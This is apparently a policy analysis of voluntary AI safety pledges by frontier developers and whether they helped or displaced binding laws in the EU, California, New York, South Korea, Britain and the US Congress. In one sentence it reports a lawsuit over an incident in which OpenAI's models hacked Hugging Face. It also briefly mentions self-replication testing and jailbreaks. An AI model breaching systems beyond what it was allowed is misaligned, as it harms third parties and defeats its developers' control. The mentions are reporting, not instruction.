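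*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a phased plan in which an agency would first make the easiest check, whether companies had published the documents they promised. Later it would check whether a company's security had reached the level its own policy required, and it might monitor computing remotely with methods that keep the content secret. Academics and nonprofits have already been checking publication without an agency, but they can't make the harder checks because a company can refuse to show them anything it has not published.

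An international agency would have weaknesses too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates several arrangements on six criteria from political theory. Voluntary AI commitments failed on four, including accountability, where the IAEA's nuclear inspections received the top rating. But both were rated "strained" on the power to correct what they oversee. A state can leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at 90 days' notice, and the IAEA depends on the Security Council for enforcement. AI inspectors would have a harder task than the IAEA's, who can count centrifuges, because a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one. These are one analyst's ratings, but they are a good reason to compare the pledges with inspectorates as they work in practice.

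### Scores on the White House pledges

The most detailed audit of the White House pledges is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers turned 30 phrases from the pledges into yes-or-no questions and answered them for 16 companies, the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, using only material the company had released by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two scorers agreed on 76% of the 480 answers. Random guessing would have produced agreement on about half, so many of these judgements must have been close.

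The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the top three (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) each earned two of the three available points. The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but that can't be right, because eleven zeros and five scores of at most two points would average no more than 21%.

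The study measures public disclosure, so a company that scored zero may still guard its weights, and it may have good reasons not to describe its defences. Only one of the eight pledges, the one on public reporting, committed companies to publish such information. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

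Weight security is also where an inspectorate would add most, because an inspector with a duty of confidentiality could examine a company's defences without publishing them. Academics can rely only on public documents. A low score therefore does not show whether the companies failed to protect their weights, but it does show that the pledges gave outsiders no way to find out.

Some of the high scores are no more informative. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnership with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All sixteen companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium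 the US AI Safety Institute had set up. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements that let the institute test their models.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Forum membership was itself the main way to earn the point for sharing information about risks, but that accounts for at most 3.3 percentage points of the gap. The members are also mostly large developers that had safety teams before they signed anything, and the Forum admits only firms that already show a commitment to safety. The first seven signatories likewise averaged 69% and the next eight only 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the first group's business already fitted the pledges better.

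That suspicion points to the study's main limitation as evidence about the pledges. It doesn't measure what the companies were doing before July 2023, so it can't separate practices that the pledges caused from ones the companies would have adopted anyway. For example, every company in the sample reported what its models could do, but they may have done so because it helps sell the models. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the commitment changed anything.

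### Disputes over compliance

A year after the White House event, critics accused several companies of breaking their pledges. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the companies' safety efforts for the website AI Lab Watch, made the most specific charges in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. He said that OpenAI's scheme for rewarding people who report flaws excluded problems with its models. He also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the pledges mention.

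In a partial admission, Meta replied that it did not test specifically for self-replication but did assess its models' ability to carry out cyber operations on their own, which might be a precursor. The Transformer article includes no reply from Microsoft or OpenAI. The later scores support Stein-Perlman, since only Anthropic and OpenAI convinced Wang's team that they had tested for every risk on the White House list.

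The charge against OpenAI is less clear. Stein-Perlman thought the pledge's wording was so vague that a reward scheme excluding many problems with models "arguably complies". A few months later, Wang's team gave OpenAI full marks for its scheme. Either OpenAI had widened the scheme by then, or the scorers read the pledge more generously than Stein-Perlman did.

Transformer also repeated a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. "We basically failed at the process," an OpenAI whistleblower told the Post. The companies had promised to test their models but hadn't said for how long, so even a hurried test might have met the pledge. Under a law, a court or regulator would eventually have decided whether the testing was adequate, but the pledges left that disagreement unresolved.

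Amazon's vice president of public policy, Shannon Kellogg, was more favourable, saying the commitments had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers and governments around the world. This is some evidence that the pledges laid groundwork, though Amazon had an interest in describing its own promises as useful.

### Which Seoul signatories published a framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required each company to publish a document. The deadline was the Paris summit of 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. In December 2025, METR counted twelve of the twenty signatories as having published one, and this is still the latest count to cover every signatory.

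METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight signatories. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published no such policy. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. A lenient count would include both, bringing the total to fourteen. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) are stricter and judge that all eight failed to honour their commitment. They note that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but that the failure was not specific to China.

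The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides a partial update on nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven of the nine had signed at Seoul, and five of those had published a framework. The other two signatories, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had not, sixteen months after the deadline. The two non-signatories, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had not published one either. This pattern is consistent with signing having made a difference, but nationality could also explain it, since both non-signatories are Chinese, as is Z.ai, which signed but did not publish.

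The timing of the companies' policies is slightly better evidence that the commitments worked. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and by the end of 2025 twelve existed. Anthropic's dates from September 2023, before the Seoul commitments, so the commitments can't explain all twelve, and by 2025 companies were also preparing for laws that would require such policies. Still, it is hard to see why Naver or G42 would have written one in this period without the Seoul commitments.

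METR also recorded which frameworks set conditions for stopping deployment and development, the two parts of the central Seoul promise. Its findings can be grouped by signatory.

| Signatories | Conditions for stopping deployment | Conditions for stopping development |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Naver, xAI | Yes | No |
| Magic, Nvidia | No | Yes |
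| Cohere | No | No |
| The eight without a framework | No | No |

By the end of 2025, only six of the twenty signatories had turned both halves of the promise into company policy. The table records whether a framework sets such conditions, but not how firm they are or who decides that a model has met them.

### How much the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team from the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored the wording of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. These cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is in charge of doing so. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

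These scores are low partly because the standard is high. It comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades of accidents to learn from. SaferAI's own staff helped adapt it to AI, and another organisation might have chosen easier criteria. The study also scores what a company's framework contains rather than what the company does, so a careful company with a short document would score badly.

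A comparison between companies avoids some of these problems. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best score any company achieved on each criterion would get 54% overall, three times the median. The typical company could therefore have promised far more by copying its competitors, without any new science. The gap was widest for governance, the division of responsibility within a company, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median was 20%. Companies can borrow most of these practices from other industries. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk.

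Other gaps reflect the state of the science as well as the companies' reluctance. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for unidentified dangers. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies improve their own risk management than to holding them to account. By that assessment, the frameworks partly do an institution's job of setting standards, but an inspector could seldom use one to show that a company had broken a commitment.

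### Promises to stop

Several companies later weakened the most demanding part of their frameworks. Anthropic's case is the best documented. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five from February 2026 or later. According to Zhang and colleagues, the February 2026 version dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause developing a model if its safety measures were inadequate.

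Anthropic explained the change by calling pausing a collective action problem, in which a company that stops alone may fall behind without making anyone safer. METR's policy director replied that the change was "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. The director also worried that, without clear thresholds, risk could rise gradually and never reach a point where anyone had to stop.

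The Future of Life Institute found the same tendency at other companies. OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Google DeepMind has in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has retreated from its earlier framework's promise that "we will stop development". Four of the six companies in the top row of the table had therefore weakened their promise by June 2026. The index does not cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

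The institute's grades deserve some caution because they partly measure agreement and cooperation with the institute. A nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, it gives companies credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. However, seven outside experts assign the grades, including Robert Trager, who led the proposal to certify whole countries. The experts gave no company more than a C+.

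The Seoul commitments let signatories revise their frameworks if they publicly explain the change. Anthropic gave a reason for its revision, but Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification, which would breach this condition. A framework that lets a company continue because a rival has is also hard to reconcile with the commitments' central promise, which makes no exception for competition.

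In other cases companies kept their pledges. Zhang and colleagues describe how Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger security and safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed one of its thresholds for help with weapons. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. In 2026 Anthropic considered its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, too dangerous to release without tight restrictions. These decisions cost money and delayed or limited sales. They are the strongest evidence that the frameworks affected conduct, though fear of lawsuits or of the US government might explain some of the caution.

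The companies kept their promises to add safeguards better than their promises to pause. A developer can add safeguards and keep competing, but a pause gives its rivals time to catch up. Han and colleagues' model of an AI race predicts roughly this, because developers in the model commit to safety only when their partners do too. If Anthropic's explanation is right, it also supports creating a binding institution, since a treaty that stopped every leading developer would remove the reason for breaking the promise.

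Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they would support a pause if developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that others could verify. The Future of Life Institute objects that neither company has offered to move first or defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A treaty could settle these three questions. Until one does, the companies' condition means that neither is obliged to slow down.

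### What the Frontier Model Forum has produced

The Frontier Model Forum has done most of the companies' joint work on sharing information and setting standards. Under a March 2025 agreement, its members share much the same information an international agency would want: flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*).

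In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced that members had shared information of these kinds. The Future of Life Institute complained that the announcement did not specify which firms had shared what. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of unfixed flaws would help attackers, but outsiders can't tell even roughly how many warnings the members have exchanged.

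Sharing information between companies also differs from reporting to a government. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called information sharing, incident reporting and incident response "distinct, complementary tools" and warned against confusing them. In a related presentation, it describes incident reporting as typically one-way, from industry to an authority, within a fixed period after an incident. The sharing agreement does not serve that purpose. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although it regularly publishes reports on misuse of its models.

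The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes the Forum's technical reports as the most comprehensive resource on putting safety frameworks into practice. The Forum is judging its own work, but few other bodies have tried to write such guidance. Even with this guidance, its members fall short of their own industry's best practice. The highest score in SaferAI's study, 34%, went to a founding member of the Forum and was twenty points below what a company could reach by copying its peers' best practices.

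Research funding is easier to verify. The fund that the Frontier Model Forum supports has allocated more than $10 million, partly for new tests of dangerous capabilities, including one on virology. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund has made two rounds of grants, and the Forum has managed it directly since the previous administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced its closure in June 2025. The Forum is still producing guidance, and is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026 on its latest framework, which concerns jailbreaks, or inputs that get past a model's safeguards.

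### Delivery and displacement

The pledges could have reduced political demand for a binding international institution whether or not they did much of its work. Officials made their choices in 2023 and 2024, when they had the companies' promises but almost no record of how well the companies kept them. The main audits appeared in 2025 and 2026, too late to influence those choices.

Poor delivery on voluntary pledges is not evidence that the pledges displaced binding rules. The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had disappointing results, but Congress still passed new safety rules.

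Officials may also notice a failure and do nothing. The British government had made legislation depend partly on its confidence in companies' voluntary measures. By the end of 2025, it could have known from published sources that eight of the twenty signatories to a text it had helped negotiate had not published a framework. Rost notes that by early 2026 Britain had still passed no law requiring companies to submit frontier models for evaluation. The lack of a law could mean that officials found the promises reassuring regardless of what companies did, or that they had never much wanted one.

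Even if companies had kept their pledges well, that would not disprove displacement either, and might make it more likely. In the Swiss and Stanford survey experiments, stronger voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation more than weaker ones did. If every Seoul signatory had published a strict framework and kept to it, diplomats would have had a better reason to put off a treaty than they had in 2024. The public would also have lost less by the delay, as long as the companies kept their word. Because the audits collected evidence only about companies, researchers who want to find out whether compliance affected demand for binding rules would have to ask officials what they knew about it and whether it changed what they were willing to propose.

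## Binding rules that followed the pledges or failed: a comparison

Officials in Brussels, Sacramento, London and Washington could all have decided that the pledges companies made at the White House and in Seoul were enough. Some of their governments passed binding rules for frontier AI, and others did not. Comparing them shows whether pledges are enough to prevent legislation, and which parts of the pledges legislators were willing to make compulsory.

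### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the White House announcement, so the pledges cannot have prompted it. They had a better chance of influencing its details. In a few lines, Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The legislators left the details to a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office was to help develop the code, taking international approaches into account. When independent experts began drafting it in autumn 2024, the Seoul commitments, only a few months old, were an obvious model.

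The final code appeared on 10 July 2025. The first commitment in its safety and security chapter is to adopt a framework, much as in the Seoul commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets the same legal duties in another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them only four months ago, on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

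### California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

Most of the Seoul commitments have a counterpart in both the EU code and SB 53.

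| Promise in Seoul, May 2024 | EU code, safety chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess severe risks before release and, where appropriate, during training | Assess four named risks throughout a model's life: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary on releasing a model |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Define levels of risk and criteria for which are acceptable | Define thresholds and publish how the company assesses them |
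| Describe measures that keep risks below the thresholds | Adopt safety and security measures | Describe the measures and how the company reviews them |
| Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above them | Proceed only if the company judges the risks acceptable | No equivalent |
| Assign responsibility within the company | Assign it, with enough resources | Describe the internal governance |
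| Publish the framework | Give the AI Office the full text, and publish a summary where necessary | Publish it, apart from trade secrets and security details |
| Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Explain how far outsiders took part |

Similar content does not prove that legislators copied the Seoul text, because Anthropic had published a framework eight months before the summit and most of these steps are ordinary risk management in other industries. California's legislature, however, recorded where it got the idea in the findings at the start of SB 53. It noted that the major developers had voluntarily made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, and it concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. SB 53 also requires companies to describe how they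 secure "unreleased model weights", a phrase from the 2023 White House pledges.

This is the clearest case in the record of pledges laying the groundwork for binding rules. The legislators treated the pledges as a description of what was feasible, and the companies' uneven performance as the reason for a law. Their argument also counts against the view that pledges displace binding rules.

Both texts require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, which the Seoul commitments did not. Signatories of the EU code have between two and fifteen days, depending on the harm. California's SB 53 gives developers fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, plaintiffs have already cited SB 53 in a class action against OpenAI over an incident in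 which its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended act closely follows the text of California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

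### What the stricter bills lost

A law that copies a pledge could still displace a stricter law, and both states had considered a stricter bill. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year, withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and be able to shut a model down. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit. SB 53 contains none of these duties.

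Newsom objected to the design of SB 1047, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He did not argue that the companies' promises made a law unnecessary. He then appointed a working group of academics, which recommended transparency rules, and SB 53 drew on its report. Transparency was probably the easiest thing to legislate because companies already had frameworks, but this is an inference that the governor's stated reasons do not confirm.

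The evidence from New York is more direct. The bill the legislature passed would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Hochul's amendments removed the ban and cut the penalties by 90 percent. She presented the result as a common standard with California, so California's law, which was modelled on voluntary practice, helped to weaken a stricter bill in New York. Industry lobbying and President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, signed the same month, added to the pressure against the bill.

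Companies promised in Seoul to stop if a model exceeded their own thresholds, but neither California nor New York forbids them to release such a model. The EU code comes close to forbidding it, though the company still decides which risks are acceptable. In California, a developer must comply with the framework it has published, but it can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Several companies have already softened their promises to pause. The American laws therefore make companies more honest about their policies without setting a minimum for how strict those policies must be.

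### The two hosts of the Seoul summit

Britain and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments together, so their governments were equally involved in the pledges. South Korea's National Assembly passed a general AI law seven months later, in December 2024, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. The law requires developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The penalties are very light, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year.

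In Britain, the Labour party won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That autumn, ministers spoke of making the existing voluntary agreements legally binding. The bill did not appear, and newspapers reported in early 2025 that ministers had delayed it to stay aligned with the new Trump administration.

The pledges cannot explain why South Korea and Britain went different ways, since both countries had the same ones. Korean legislators had been working on AI bills for several years before the summit, while British officials had decided in 2023 to wait. Britain's later delay was reportedly due to foreign policy rather than satisfaction with the companies. Still, a government that wants to avoid annoying Washington can delay more easily if it can point to companies' promises, and the pledges may have had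 this small effect in Britain.

### Washington on 29 September 2026

Exactly a year after Newsom signed SB 53, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord, whose formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls:

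1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

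The third layer goes further than SB 53, which requires a company to explain how it uses outside assessors but not to hire any. However, each company chooses its own auditor, and the four layers do not require it to publish the auditor's findings. A regulator would have no right to see the report either.

The accord carries no penalty, and no public body enforces it. Trump called it "morally binding". When reporters asked why they should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Duball notes that Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with misuse of AI, but did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which might treat a broken pledge as a deceptive practice.

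"Over time," the signatories wrote, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and they promised to carry out the steps whether or not anyone required them to (webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the passage in full). The 2026 text treats legislation only as a possibility, with no date or condition, which is a retreat from 2023, when the White House presented that year's pledges as a first step towards binding obligations.

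Since then the White House's AI task force and the companies have agreed on deadlines for the companies to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, notes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. Even so, the deadlines give outsiders something to check, which the White House pledges of 2023 mostly lacked.

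#### The bill that failed the same day

Earlier on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have had to adopt safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

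Warner tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. The defeat therefore shows very little about how many other senators would have voted for the bill.

The order of events does not support the claim that the voluntary text displaced the binding one, although it appeared within hours of the binding one's failure. More than two weeks earlier, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) had reported that senators disagreed about how far a safety bill should go. At 4:43 on the morning of the 29th, before the companies' leaders had met the president, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the November elections. Cruz blamed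 the lack of an agreement between the parties and called himself "frustrated by that". He could have known that an accord was coming, so the dates alone do not exclude some influence.

Cruz's stated reasons do not mention the accord. Roll Call reports that he said on the Senate floor that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He wanted federal standards that also dealt with the "patchwork" of state laws, warned against legislating hastily, and described AI as a race with China. He also said he was still working with two other senators on his own bill about catastrophic risks. A day later he blocked a bill by a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn, that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes (Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*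 (2026)). The accord does not cover deepfakes, so Cruz evidently did not need a pledge on a subject to oppose a bill about it.

House Speaker Mike Johnson came much closer to offering the accord as a substitute. Outside the White House after the meeting, he did not commit to any legislation and instead praised a "statement of principles" from the industry with "layers of internal and external review". Supporters of the displacement argument could cite this as evidence, but Johnson also gave other reasons for having no bill ready. He told reporters that the technology had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

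Administration officials already preferred self-regulation before the accord, which put that preference into practice. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said in mid-September that developers were responsible for making their technology safe and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He favored product liability over a system of approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

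The people who signed the accord disagreed about what it was for. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks treated it as mission accomplished, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei stressed that it was only "a start". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called it "a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though with questions left open. Responding to this general approach, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks.

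#### Demand in Congress after the accord

Most legislators who wanted a law kept pressing for one, which suggests that the accord did not absorb much political demand. Two weeks before the signing, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On the day of the signing, Hawley published an article calling for mandatory tests before release. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock market launches in history would put safety before profit. Two days after the signing, Warner promised to keep pushing, as Belmore reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

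Republican Thom Tillis took a position between the two camps. He wanted officials to bring the industry together, find out which "self-imposed regs" it could work with, and perhaps build a certification scheme from them. This approach treats voluntary commitments as groundwork for binding rules, but it also lets the industry set the starting point for those rules.

The better test will come in January 2027, when a Democratic-led Congress takes office. By then the first deadlines under the accord will have passed or be close. If legislators cite the companies' compliance as a reason to do nothing, or a missed deadline as a reason to act, the accord's effect on political demand will be directly visible. LaCasse reports that new debates on AI safety are expected, and that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has already asked Congress for a standalone AI regulator.

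### After the American refusal at the UN

A week before the accord, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, so the accord cannot have caused that refusal. The older pledges probably did not cause it either, because on his return to office Trump had revoked the executive order that required American diplomats to promote them abroad.

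The Trump administration has been just as reluctant to accept non-binding international agreements. In February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit's non-binding declaration. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. Since the administration refused even the Paris declaration, it would probably reject a treaty whether or not companies had made pledges.

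The Trump administration could use voluntary commitments as an alternative to binding international institutions. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported both Trump's refusal to cooperate with China and his announcement of the self-regulation accord. Self-regulation at home is consistent with refusing cooperation abroad, but that does not mean either one led to the other.

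Other governments kept seeking international agreement. France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, at a meeting President Emmanuel Macron of France held in Paris and by video. So did ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. They promised outside testing and mechanisms for shutting models down (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). Macron listed three priorities, which were independent public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of warnings after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers.

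CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacked teeth. The call contains no shared limits on risk, which ministers had agreed in Seoul to work on. It is also weaker because the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Mistral signed, but by June it had still not published the framework it had promised in Seoul.

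France called for worldwide regulation at the Security Council in September but obtained only a voluntary text, the Paris Call, in November. The two countries that matter most would not sign even this pledge, so it is hard to believe that they would have signed something stricter. This weakens any argument that the pledge displaced a treaty by taking up French diplomats' effort. France, Finland and the Netherlands also belong to the EU and already have binding rules for the companies in their markets, so for them the Paris Call added to existing law.

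The Dumfries House Principles followed in early December. King Charles III had invited AI developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that organises conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text, and the companies that signed included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The ten principles commit developers to prudence, fairness and human dignity, to models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", to keeping humans in control, and to protecting the environment.

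LaCasse describes the binding nature of the principles as unclear. Their wording is a more basic problem because an auditor could check whether a company has hired an outside evaluator but would struggle to check whether it has been prudent. The principles are also a poor test of whether voluntary commitments displace binding rules, because neither a charity nor a British monarch can impose a law on companies instead. A few days before the signing, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had called for global cooperation on AI and warned of a "tipping point", so the negotiations had not persuaded his government that the problem was under control.

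Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three of these texts in the autumn of 2026. Google and Microsoft each signed two. Both signed the King's text, but Google's other signature was in Washington and Microsoft's was in Paris. Because the texts are voluntary, a company can choose the promises and hosts that suit it.

### The cases side by side

All of these governments acted after companies had made broadly similar promises, which leaves other differences to account for the outcomes.

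| Place | Official plans for binding rules | Outcome by December 2026 | Main causes other than the pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act proposed in 2021 | Binding duties since August 2025, and fines possible since August 2026 | Law already under way before the pledges |
| California | SB 1047 vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in force since January 2026 | No federal law, and a working group that favoured transparency |
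| New York | Stricter bill passed in June 2025 | Weaker RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | California's example, lobbying and federal pressure |
| South Korea | Several years of AI bills | Law in force since January 2026, with light fines | Law already under way before the summit |
| Britain | Bill promised in 2024 | Bill delayed, with no evaluation law by early 2026 | Reported wish to stay in step with Washington |
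| US Congress | Several bills, including Warner's in 2026 | No general frontier safety law | Party disagreement, state laws and rivalry with China |
| International body for frontier AI | Proposals but no mandate to negotiate | None | Refusal by the United States, and rivalry with China |

Four of the seven rows end in binding law, so pledges do not always prevent it. Binding law also does not seem to require pledges, at least in the EU and South Korea, where legislators had started work before the pledges. Pledges could still delay or weaken a law. The two American states provide some evidence of weakening, since both ended with rules close to what the companies had already promised and without the bans in earlier bills.

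The comparison has serious limits as a test. Every government in it could see the same pledges, so nobody can observe what these governments would have done if the companies had promised nothing. The governments also influenced each other. New York borrowed from California, Britain watched Washington, and California legislated partly because Congress had not. Some companies probably wrote their frameworks because they expected the EU and the American states to require them. If so, expected laws shaped the voluntary practices as well as the other way around.

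Procedure matters too, because the more consent a rule requires, the less likely it is to pass, whatever companies have promised. A state legislature can pass a bill by majority vote, while Warner's attempt needed the consent of every senator and a treaty binds only the countries that accept it. A wish to protect local developers does not explain why California regulated and Britain waited, since California is home to several of the largest developers and Britain had less to lose.

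The last row matters most for an international institution, and it shows that no binding international body followed any of the pledges. This fits equally well with the pledges having displaced such a body and with the most powerful states having refused one. Autonomous weapons offer a partial check. By 2023, governments had discussed them at the UN for about a decade without agreeing on a treaty, even though no government had collected safety pledges from companies in that field on the scale of those made at the White House and in Seoul. Disagreement between states was enough to hold up a treaty there and could have been enough for frontier AI as well, though the AI pledges may also have contributed.
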